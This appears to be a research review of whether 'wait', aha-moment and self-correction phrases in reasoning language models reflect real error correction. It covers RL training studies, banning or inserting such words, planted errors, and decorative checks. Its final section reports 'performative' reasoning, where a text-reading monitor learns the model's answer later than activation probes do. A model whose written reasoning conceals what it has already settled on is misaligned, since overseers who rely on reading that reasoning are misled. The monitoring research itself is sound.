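In another experiment, training models on more examples of successful correction did not teach them to correct themselves more often. The researchers took about 6,000 problems and varied the share of training traces that contained a correction from 0% to 100%. Accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points between versions of the same model, with no consistent trend. After a wrong candidate answer, the chance that the next one would be right stayed between about 4% and 6%.

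### Tasks with more than one right answer

Mathematics problems give a model something definite to check. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) chose the more open task of writing new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people look past an intuitive wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A new question had to set a similar trap, have one correct answer and not copy an existing test question.

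Eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced four questions in each of 64 sessions. Other language models judged the results, and they agreed only moderately with human judges. When a question failed, the model had to explain the failure and write itself advice before trying again. The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%.

Of the 567 retries that failed, 85.36% failed in the same way as before. Just over a quarter of all retries succeeded, so about 60% of all retries repeated the original kind of failure. Some repetition would occur by chance because a few kinds of failure were very common. The researchers estimated that random failures from the same mix would have matched 74.69% of the time, about 11 points below the observed rate.

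Reflection may explain little of the improvement. Asking for a replacement without any self-advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of self-advice, and the third, an explanation of the failure, recovered roughly one more question. Weatherhead and colleagues argue that the models mostly benefited from having another chance. In one case, o4-mini submitted a well-known riddle about lily pads, with an incorrect claim that it was not part of the test. Its second attempt was the same riddle, with an argument for choosing it.

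These models reflected because the researchers told them to, so the result doesn't directly measure the unprompted "wait" in a reasoning trace. *ReFlect* (2026) also prompted models to reflect, on tasks that included household planning and questions about financial reports. On those two tasks, every reflection block from a Qwen model was boilerplate, with lines such as "No contradictions with earlier steps." Across 60 problems from six domains, the Qwen model changed its answer once, from one wrong answer to another, and a Llama model never did.

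## Are answers that contain reflection more often right?

Comparing the accuracy of whole responses with and without reflection accounts for corrections a model makes before its first candidate answer, which counting changes between answers misses. Liu and colleagues made this comparison for R1-Zero, using MATH questions where at least one of eight responses contained reflection. For each question, they sampled 100 responses and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than the others.

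That is close to what chance would produce. If reflection had nothing to do with accuracy, the reflective responses would be more accurate on about half of the questions, or fewer if some questions were so easy that every response was right. The result can't distinguish between no effect and a small benefit, because the comparison for any one question is very noisy. If R1-Zero gets a question right 60% of the time and 10 of the 100 responses contain reflection, the difference in accuracy between the two groups has a standard error of √(0.24/10 + 0.24/90), or about 16 percentage points. A real benefit of five points would be too small to detect on that question, though it might show up in an average over all of them. Liu and colleagues also point out that reflection could help a model explore during training even if it doesn't help when the model answers questions later.

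### A stricter definition of an aha moment

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran a much larger comparison in 2026. They looked for changes of strategy, or reasoning shifts, and reserved "aha moment" for a shift that comes with a new ability to solve a problem. By their definition, a model has an aha moment on question q at training checkpoint k if three conditions hold:

1. Prior failure: at every earlier checkpoint, the share of right answers to q is below δ₁.
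2. Prior stability: at every earlier checkpoint, the share of responses to q that contain a shift is below δ₂.
3. Gain: at checkpoint k, P(right | q, shift) − P(right | q) > δ₃.

They estimated each share from eight responses and tried several thresholds, up to two in eight for δ₁ and δ₂. Even with lenient settings, few combinations of question and checkpoint qualified.

The definition rules out aha moments on any problem the model already solves half the time, even if reconsidering helps it. But with eight responses, a single lucky one can satisfy the third condition. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to minimize 1/a + 1/b + 4/c + 16/d for positive numbers that add up to 1. One response reached an infinite value, switched to a standard inequality and got 64, which is correct. Of the eight responses, only this one contained a shift and only this one was right, so the "gain" was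 100% − 12.5%, or 87.5 points. Another example has the same gain, but its printed answer is −1/27. The question asks for a sum of absolute values of integers, and the right answer is 27, so this aha moment looks like a marking error.

Most of the paper's evidence therefore comes from ordinary shifts, whether or not they meet the definition. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO separately on cryptic crossword clues, mathematics problems, and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free one car. They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and tested 20 checkpoints at four temperatures, with eight responses per problem, which produced 723,200 responses. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and collected 160,000 responses from each.

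The researchers counted a shift only when there was a cue word and GPT-4o also found a real change of plan, such as rejecting a hypothesis or switching methods. They recorded "no shift" whenever GPT-4o's judgment was uncertain.

### What the comparison found

Across all three trained models, 6.31% of responses contained a shift. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 2.57% of responses with a shift and 16.44% of those without one.

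Rush Hour exaggerates that contrast. The model solved almost none of these puzzles, yet it changed strategy on them far more often than on the other tasks. Rush Hour accounted for about 83% of the responses with a shift, compared with 41% of those without. When the puzzles are excluded, about 15% of responses with a shift were right, compared with 28% of those without. Responses with a shift were therefore right about half as often as the others, rather than one-sixth as often when the puzzles are included.

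| Model and task | Responses with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.50% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.04% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 2.51% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
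| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 4.96% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

The researchers adjusted for difficulty using regressions that compare responses to the same problem. On mathematics, this reduced the gap from 18.4 points to 8.3 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 37.9 to 8.3 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 17.6 to 5.3 for Llama. Differences between problems therefore explain more than half of the raw gap in each model, and nearly four-fifths in Qwen2.5-7B. The remaining five to eight points may come from attempts that were already going badly before the shift.

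Crosswords are the exception, because responses with a shift were right twice as often as those without one. The advantage was largest at low temperatures. After adjustment it fell to 3.3 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Only about 1,000 crossword responses contained a shift, and far fewer of these were independent cases, because the eight responses to a clue are nearly identical at a temperature of 0.

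The researchers also looked for conditions under which shifts might help, but shifts did not become beneficial later in training. When they split the mathematics responses by entropy, the raw gap was 22.9 points among the more confident 80% of responses and 7.4 points among the rest. Shifts were therefore less strongly associated with failure when the model was uncertain, but they were still not associated with success.

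### How far the result can be trusted

We can't conclude much about models like R1-Zero from such light training. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 31% to 35% on mathematics and from 7.7% to 10% on crosswords, while Rush Hour stayed near zero. The larger models gained 4.8 and 8.2 points. All three had already learned to follow instructions, and the mathematics prompt limited them to 750 tokens, whereas R1-Zero learned to write thousands. If useful self-correction requires long training and long responses, this experiment would have missed it.

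The prompts also asked the model to reconsider. The crossword prompt told it to check its answer and, if a check failed, to start again with "Wait, we need to reconsider". A shift on a crossword clue may therefore result from this instruction, which makes it a poor test of what models do unprompted.

The detector was designed to avoid false alarms, so it probably undercounts shifts. It also read only the first 4,096 characters of each trace, so it could have missed many shifts in longer responses. The people who labelled the 20 validation examples found the task hard. Their agreement with one another averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.42, much lower than GPT-4o's agreement with their majority view.

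The paper's main text gives DeepSeek-R1's shift rate on mathematics as 0.00–0.25%, but the summary table gives 4.96%. The appendix's rates by temperature range from 4.70% to 5.17% and average 4.96%, so the lower range is probably left over from an earlier version. A bigger problem is that R1 got only about half of these MATH problems right, while the eight reasoning models in *First Try Matters* averaged about 95% on the same set. If R1 was working under the same 750-token limit, the limit cut short the reasoning that the test was meant to examine.

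Some of the appendix's regressions are also unreliable. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at lower temperatures, the reported effects equal the raw gap times the share of responses with a shift. On mathematics at temperature 0, for example, the gap of 23.64 points times the share of 1.866% gives the reported 0.44 points. These effects don't seem to be adjusted for differences between problems, and they make the association look far weaker than the main regressions do.

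None of this means that a change of strategy is a good sign, because on mathematics it is negatively associated with correct answers in every model tested. But the title's claim that insight is an illusion is much broader than evidence from small, lightly trained models can support.

### Does a forced second attempt measure reflection?

The same paper reports that reconsideration can help when the researchers trigger it. After the model's first response, they queried it again with the cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. On crosswords, accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point, with 5,380 answers corrected and 5,004 made wrong.

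The larger models had mixed results. The last two columns below show the share of wrong first answers that each model corrected and the share of right first answers that it changed to wrong ones.

| Model (mathematics) | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
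| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

The smallest model was as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as to fix a wrong one, so it doesn't seem able to distinguish between them. Its accuracy improved only because about two-thirds of its first answers were wrong. Llama changed so many right answers to wrong ones that its second attempt was less accurate than its first.

An extra try alone can't explain the gains, because the researchers scored only the second answer, not the better of the two. On average, a fresh attempt with the original prompt would be right 32.2% of the time and would correct as many answers as it spoiled. So something about the second query helped the Qwen models, perhaps the call to reconsider or perhaps the extra room to write. The paper doesn't make clear whether the model could see its first response. If it could, the second query let it finish work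 that the token limit had cut off. Otherwise, the model had nothing to reflect on, and the cue was just a different prompt. A second query with a neutral cue would have helped to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

The researchers recommend triggering reconsideration when the model is uncertain. In a larger set of mathematics responses, accuracy rose by 15.4 points for the most uncertain fifth and 5.8 points for the rest. But the most uncertain responses started at 19.7% accuracy, so they had more errors to fix. When the researchers controlled for whether the first answer was right, uncertainty no longer predicted success on the second attempt in that set. It still predicted success in a smaller follow-up with three other cues, so the case for the recommendation is unsettled.

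Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, ran a better-controlled version. They collected wrong responses from the base models Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, cut each one off between 20% and 90% of the way through, and had the model continue, either with or without a short expression of doubt such as "Wait, is that correct?" The cues led to a right answer for around 15% of the wrong responses. Without a cue, the model sometimes reached a right answer after an early cut, but hardly ever after a cut at 90%. The cues therefore helped more than just letting the model try again from the same point. But like Essential AI's test with planted errors, the experiment included no right answers, so it didn't measure how often a cue turns a right answer into a wrong one.

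Kim and colleagues also examined doubts that models raised without a visible contradiction or failed check. In four reasoning models, only 15.8% to 37.3% of these doubts occurred in traces that had gone wrong, and the rest were about correct work. These percentages are hard to judge without knowing how many traces were wrong overall. If 20% of a model's traces contain an error, about 20% of randomly placed doubts would also occur in faulty traces. Still, the results help explain why responses containing "wait" are not reliably better or worse than those without it. Most successful corrections (65% to 78%) followed an explicit sign of trouble, such as a contradiction.

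### Larger models and longer traces

No one appears to have replicated the checkpoint study on larger models, but *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) had already compared responses to the same question from ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120B. It used 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 graduate-level science questions, with 16 responses to each.

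Long traces nearly always contain some reflection, so a comparison of responses with and without it would have told them little. They measured the review ratio instead, which is the share of a trace's characters spent checking, restating or going back over existing work. A language model labelled each passage as review or progress and agreed with human labels 90% of the time. To remove differences between questions, the researchers subtracted each question's average from both the review ratio and the score for correctness:

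corr( x_qi − x̄_q , y_qi − ȳ_q )

Here x_qi is the review ratio of response i to question q, y_qi is 1 if that response is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the bars mark averages over the responses to the question.

For most models, responses with less review were more often right, especially on hard mathematics problems. On easier problems the results were mixed, and some DeepSeek models did better with more review. The clearest exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose mathematics responses were more accurate overall when they contained more review. Whether more review goes with lower accuracy may therefore depend on how a developer trained the model to check its work.

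Feng and colleagues found a more consistent pattern in abandoned attempts. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a graph of reasoning steps and mark the branches the model had abandoned. The failed-step fraction is the share of all steps that are in those branches. A lower fraction went with higher accuracy in all ten models, on both mathematics and science. This includes Claude, whose right answers contained more checking but a smaller share of failed steps. Choosing the response with the lowest fraction out of 64 raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points over a random choice. The researchers call this causal evidence, but choosing among finished responses shows only that the fraction predicts accuracy.

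In their editing experiment, they intervened directly on 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120B. They cut each trace off after a failed branch and had the model continue from there eight times. They then repeated this with the branch deleted, and again with a short summary in its place.

| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
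| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt continues to influence the model after it has backtracked. For R1, replacing the branch with a summary worked nearly as well as deleting it, so mentioning the failure did little harm once the full text was gone. Some of the improvement may have come just from going back to an earlier point, whatever the deleted text contained, because every trace had ended in a wrong answer. Deleting an equally long stretch of ordinary reasoning would have tested this.

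The timing of backtracking may also matter. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, scored each line of 6,000 Qwen3-8B traces on AIME problems for how strongly it retracted or redid earlier work. With a moderate threshold for counting a line as backtracking, at least 93% of right traces contained some, as did nearly all wrong ones. On AIME 2024, backtracking typically first appeared after about 2,000 words in right traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. Wrong traces also contained over twice as many clusters of backtracking, and a line in their last twentieth was about five times as likely to be backtracking as one in the last twentieth of a right trace.

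A trace with one early correction can therefore still end in a right answer, but repeated reversals near the end are a warning sign. These comparisons pool all the questions, however, and the wrong traces were more than twice as long. Hard problems probably produce both the late reversals and the wrong answers. The pattern could still help decide when to stop a model, even if the reversals don't cause the errors.

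Backtracking, by contrast, was associated with higher accuracy in a model that reasons without writing words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which multiple-choice answer the model favored at each internal step. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer for at least three steps and later switched to another. Accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. The two results don't conflict, because this definition of backtracking includes only actual changes of answer, while a written "wait" often comes with no change.

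*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including some of the most recent, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 400 rebus puzzles, in which the arrangement of pictures or characters suggests a word or phrase. Such puzzles should suit sudden insight. In responses where both an initial and a final answer were readable, the final answers were more accurate for every model, by 0.6 to 11.4 points. Models corrected 3% to 23% of their wrong initial answers and changed at most 11% of their right ones to wrong ones.

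Those comparisons cover only an unrepresentative part of the data. Doubao 2.1 Pro's initial answers were right 85.6% of the time in this subset, but its accuracy over all 400 puzzles was 41.2%. The recorded reasoning averaged only 105 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with about 19,200 for Kimi K3, so the records probably omit much of some models' reasoning.

The traces suggest that noticing a problem often fails to help because models don't revise effectively or don't keep the better interpretations they produce. Qwen 3.7 Plus identified a conflict between its answer and the clues in 77.8% of its traces, but made an effective revision in fewer than half of those. Doubao produced a better interpretation of a puzzle 1,084 times and did not keep it in 653 of them.

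## What happens when the phrases are removed or inserted?

Some reasoning models lose little accuracy when researchers stop them from writing "wait". Inserting the word helps most when the text before it contains an error the model can already fix.

Editing a response lets researchers choose where "wait" appears, so they can separate the word's effect from the effect of whatever went wrong before it. Comparing finished responses can't do this. But edits can have unintended effects. Banning "but" as a sign of doubt also removes it as an ordinary conjunction, and an inserted paragraph may be unlike anything the model would have written.

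### Banning the words

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested a method called NoWait in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They took a list of 17 words from QwQ-32B's traces on AIME 2025, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "verify", but also "but", "now" and "any". At every step, NoWait gives tokens containing these words such a low score that the model almost never picks them. The researchers excluded accidental matches from the ban by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".

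| Model | Benchmark | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with words banned | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AMC 2023 | 91.3% | 95.5% | −30% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 71.3% | −16% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AMC 2023 | 90.0% | 96.0% | −28% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 69.3% | −26% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 59.3% | 62.7% | −23% |
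| Qwen3-32B | AMC 2023 | 97.5% | 96.7% | −13% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 81.3% | 83.3% | −16% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 64.4% | −14% |

The changes on AIME are too small to mean much. Each year's AIME set has 30 problems and each model answered them five times, so two percentage points is three responses out of 150. Two models gained more on AMC, but that doesn't necessarily mean the words were harmful. Responses that reached 32,768 tokens without finishing counted as wrong, so a shorter trace could score better just by finishing in time.

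The models still needed to reason. With a prompt meant to skip the reasoning and a limit of 10,000 tokens, QwQ-32B scored only 40% on AIME 2025. The models could also still check their work. In its normal trace for one AMC problem, Qwen3-32B went through essentially the same algebra five times, with remarks such as "let me check again". With the words banned, it discarded a false root and tested the solution in both original equations. So although these models can do without the words, NoWait doesn't show that checking is unnecessary.

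Banning the words reduced accuracy more on questions about images. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking's traces became about half as long, and its average accuracy on four benchmarks fell by 3.4 points. On one benchmark, accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%.

### Why distilled models can lose more

Wang and colleagues found larger accuracy losses in three smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, a method called distillation. Banning the words lowered their accuracy by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. The researchers attribute the larger losses to distillation, but size could explain them just as well, because the distilled models had 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters while the model trained by reinforcement learning had 32 billion.

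A similar experiment on a larger distilled model makes size a less likely explanation. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on DeepSeek-R1's responses to 920 old AIME problems. They then banned words that the distilled model used far more often than a model with R1-Zero-like training, including "wait", "maybe", "alternatively", "but" and "me". They used GPT-4o to count instances of self-questioning in each response, such as backtracking or verifying a step.

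| Benchmark | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with words banned | Self-questioning per response, normal | Self-questioning per response, words banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 61.2% | 50.3% | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 52.9% | 38.0% | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 34.6% | 26.4% | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 60.0% | 56.0% | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| MATH500 | 93.8% | 91.7% | 5.8 | 3.5 |

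Elsewhere the paper reports the normal score on AIME 2025 as 50.0%, which would reduce that loss from 14.9 points to 12.0. With either figure, the ban lowered scores most on hard competition problems.

More than half of the self-questioning remained when the phrases were banned. In one response, the model switched from English to Chinese, which the ban didn't cover, in the middle of its working. It wrote the Chinese for "but wait a moment", then wrote that it might have missed some cases. The model found another way to express doubt, so it had learned more than how to use an English word.

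The loss of accuracy is harder to interpret because it could come from the missing checks or from the difficulty of writing without "but" and "me". Banning equally common words that have nothing to do with reflection would help separate the two. The banned words are also not needed for a score of this size. DAPO-32B, a model trained from the same base with R1-Zero-like training, almost never wrote "wait" and scored 50.6% on AIME 2024, about the same as the distilled model under the ban.

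Not every distilled model loses much accuracy when these words are suppressed. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) penalized "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and several similar words in a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. This shortened responses by about 1,000 tokens each, with minimal loss of accuracy at all five difficulty levels. A penalty makes a word less likely without necessarily ruling it out, so it may reduce accuracy less than a ban.

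The same paper also found that inserting a single "wait" made further ones about 100 times as likely over the next 20 positions. A cluster of "wait"s may therefore result partly from the first one rather than from a series of separate doubts.

### Structure or content?

Distillation also lets researchers edit the traces before a model learns from them. Li, Cao and colleagues did this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), using long traces that contained reflection and backtracking. Training on wrong solutions or removing the reasoning keywords had little effect on the resulting model. The structure of the trace, meaning how its steps follow from and return to one another, was critical.

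This agrees with Gandhi and colleagues' finding that Llama could learn useful habits from wrong Countdown solutions. It also fits the results of *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 traces from a Google reasoning model. Only 53.6% of the traces reached the right answer, and training took just 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Because the training was so brief and included so many wrong answers, it probably taught the model to use mathematical abilities it already had.

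Removing the keywords from the training data did little harm, but banning them while Hu and colleagues' model was writing lowered its score by up to 15 points. One possible explanation is that a model trained without "wait" learns another way to move from an attempt to a check, whereas a model trained with the word must find a substitute mid-answer when it is banned. If so, part of the drop comes from the interruption itself.

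### Adding "Wait" when the model tries to stop

The s1 paper is better known for a technique it used after training. When the model was about to end its reasoning, Muennighoff and colleagues suppressed the end marker and appended "Wait" instead. In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop. After the added "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

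Preventing the model from stopping raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%. The test has only 30 problems, so that is 17 right answers instead of 15. The gain leveled off after the researchers did this six times, and doing it too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) examined s1's published outputs and found that much of the change in accuracy came from the model changing its answers to a few problems. After the first "Wait", s1 had one problem right and another wrong, and after the second, the reverse was true. Its accuracy rose after the fourth "Wait" and fell after the fifth, so someone who didn't know the right answers would have no way to tell when to stop adding "Wait".

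The s1 paper also showed accuracy rising smoothly with the length of the reasoning. Wu attributes most of that rise to runs where the researchers cut the reasoning short and forced an early answer. Ordinary models that had never trained on long reasoning traces produced the same kind of curve. The lower accuracy of unfinished solutions doesn't show that extending a finished one would improve it.

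Wu then tried "Wait" on four other models, running AIME 2024 three times on each. After each "Wait", Wu prompted the model again with the whole conversation, which differs slightly from the s1 method. One of DeepSeek-V3's runs produced nonsense, so Wu left it out.

| Model | Initial accuracy | After one "Wait" | After two | Answers unchanged by the first "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
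| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

The largest gain was three responses out of 90, for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. DeepSeek-V3's second re-check repeated the first verbatim 86.7% of the time, often after an opening such as "Let's re-check this". Wu calls this "fake reflection". Raising the temperature made the wording more varied, but lowered accuracy for most of the models and often left the answers unchanged.

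### Planting something to correct

On AIME, "Wait" may fail because the model can't solve the problem, in which case no amount of re-checking will help. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by starting with questions the model usually gets right and planting bad reasoning in its trace. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, did this with five models distilled from R1, which had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They used questions in mathematics, science and programming, and four kinds of planted text:

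- Uninformative text contains only filler, such as "Let me break this down step by step".
- Irrelevant text works on a completely different question.
- Misdirecting text answers a slightly altered version of the question.
- Incorrect text answers the right question but makes mistakes and reaches a wrong answer.

One question gives the values of a fifth-degree polynomial p at 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and asks for p(8), which is 3/56. The misdirecting text is a solution for p(6) of a cubic instead. The incorrect text is a calculation that ends with p(8) = 1/9 and a statement that the calculation is correct. The researchers placed the text at the start of the model's reasoning and left the reasoning unfinished, so the model could continue and change its approach.

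Without any planted text, every model averaged above 70% accuracy. Every kind of planted text lowered accuracy, by up to 92% of the original score. Yang and colleagues then added "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the planted text. Accuracy rose by 15 to 34 percentage points after incorrect text and full-length misdirecting text, and by 2 to 13 points in the other cases. The phrase therefore has a causal effect, but after incorrect or full-length misdirecting text, accuracy still reached at most about half of its original level. Prompting the models to look for mistakes and correct them made almost no difference.

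When the researchers asked whether a piece of text addressed the question, the larger models identified irrelevant text almost perfectly, but they still followed it when it appeared in their own reasoning. When the models' reasoning began with a short irrelevant passage, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest.

Yang and colleagues also read 30 failures and 30 successes from the 70-billion-parameter model after short irrelevant openings. In 29 of the failures, the model had at least one aha moment but only re-examined details of the wrong problem. In 16 of the successes, a similar passage led the model to notice that it was working on the wrong question. Because these phrases appeared in both groups, their presence did not reliably show whether the model had found the real problem.

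These openings are unusual in a model's own reasoning. A model seldom starts a polynomial problem by discussing photosynthesis, and the full-length incorrect texts already ended with a final answer, where a model would normally stop. The incorrect texts are the most realistic because they came from a smaller model in the same family. As in Essential AI's "Wait," test on base models, the researchers inserted no correct reasoning, so they couldn't measure how often "But wait" would change a right answer to a wrong one.

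Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, has a neater way to separate a lack of knowledge from a failure to use it. The same error appears either in the user's message or in the model's own response. If the question is 1 + 1, for example, either the user or the model gives the answer 3. A model that corrects the user but not itself must know enough to fix the error. Tsui calls the difference a blind spot:

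blind spot = 1 − P(right | error in the model's response) / P(right | same error in the user's message)

For 14 models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Appending "Wait" to the faulty response reduced it by 89.3%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on the planted errors rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% scored by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot even without the added "Wait".

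Tsui traces the difference to training data. In five common collections of example answers, the median number of markers such as "wait", "but" and "hmm" per example was zero. In two collections of reasoning traces, it was 30 and 170. Tsui fine-tuned a Llama model on 5,306 reasoning traces, over 98% of them from outside mathematics. On grade-school word problems, the model then corrected 36.3% of the errors planted in its own output and 55.6% of those planted in the user's message. Fine-tuning thus reduced its blind spot from 97.1% to 34.7%. Since the traces contained so little mathematics, the model probably learned a general habit of correcting itself, which again suggests that the structure of the traces matters more than their content.

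Tsui planted these errors, and most of them were easy, so the results don't show that "Wait" unlocks a large hidden ability. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. This helps explain why "Wait" had a large effect here but little effect in Wu's tests. The word can prompt a model to fix an error that it would have noticed in someone else's work, but many of a model's own errors on hard problems are ones it would miss there too.

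### Altering one step at a time

Zhao and colleagues' True-Thinking Score measures how much a model's answer depends on a single sentence that the model wrote itself. Suppose altering a sentence that checks earlier work lowers the probability of the original answer from 95% to 93% when the earlier work is intact, and from 40% to 10% when the numbers in that work are also altered. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.02 + 0.30)/2, or 0.16.

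Most sentences score far lower. On AIME problems, Zhao and colleagues found an average score of about 0.03 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, with 6.4% of sentences scoring above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. Among sentences that verified earlier work, about 12% scored below 0.005, compared with 21% in Nemotron-1.5B, a small Nvidia model. They call such steps decorative. In a later test on the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron3-Nano, altering one verification step changed the probability of the answer by less than one part in 100 billion.

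So some checks are decorative, but the figures don't show that checks are decorative more often than other sentences. The overall average is so low that many ordinary calculations must also score close to zero, and the paper includes several examples. But the 0.005 cut-off is strict. In another test on Nemotron, sentences scoring below 0.03 seemed to have about as little influence as those scoring zero, so the share of checks with no real influence could be well above 12% or 21%.

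A useful sentence can also score low early in a hard problem, when the model may have almost no chance of giving its eventual answer, whatever the sentence contains. This may partly explain why later sentences tend to score higher. Changing a number can also turn a correct equation into an obviously false one. If the model detects and ignores the false version, its answer stays the same, and the original sentence appears to have had no effect.

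The better evidence for decorative checking comes from altering the working before the lowest-scoring checks while leaving the checks correct. The models followed the altered numbers and got the answer wrong. This test is artificial, because a model would seldom write a correct check directly after working that contradicts it. But it is close to the situation in which a check is supposed to help, where the correct calculation comes right after an error.

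## Do the phrases track what happens inside the model?

Some checks may have no effect because the model has already settled on its answer before it writes them. To find out how often this happens, *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared what two large reasoning models wrote with what could be read from their activations. On easy questions, the final answer was often readable near the start of the trace, long before the text gave it. But the models backtracked and reconsidered only about half as often when their activations indicated steady confidence, which suggests these passages are not just for show.

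### Three ways to read an answer early

The two models were DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b. They answered questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects, and from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Every question had four options. The researchers took the first part of a trace, up to some point, and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

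- A probe reads the activations for the text so far.
- Forced answering ends the reasoning at that point and makes the model choose an option immediately.
- A monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the text. It names the option that the model seems to be heading for, or replies "N/A" if the text doesn't show one.

All three methods aim to predict the answer the model will give, whether or not it is right.

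An ordinary probe, which uses the activations at a single token, averaged 32% accuracy on R1's MMLU traces, barely above chance. The researchers instead used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far and combines their activations. It averaged 88%, so the trace contained information about the answer, but not at every token.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the beginning, while the monitor's accuracy caught up later. On GPQA Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in writing without revealing an answer it already strongly favors. To measure this, they compared how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace. A difference near zero means the text and the activations became informative at about the same rate.

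| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answering compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's results differ sharply between easy and hard questions. For gpt-oss-120b, the difference on hard questions is still about half as large as on easy ones.

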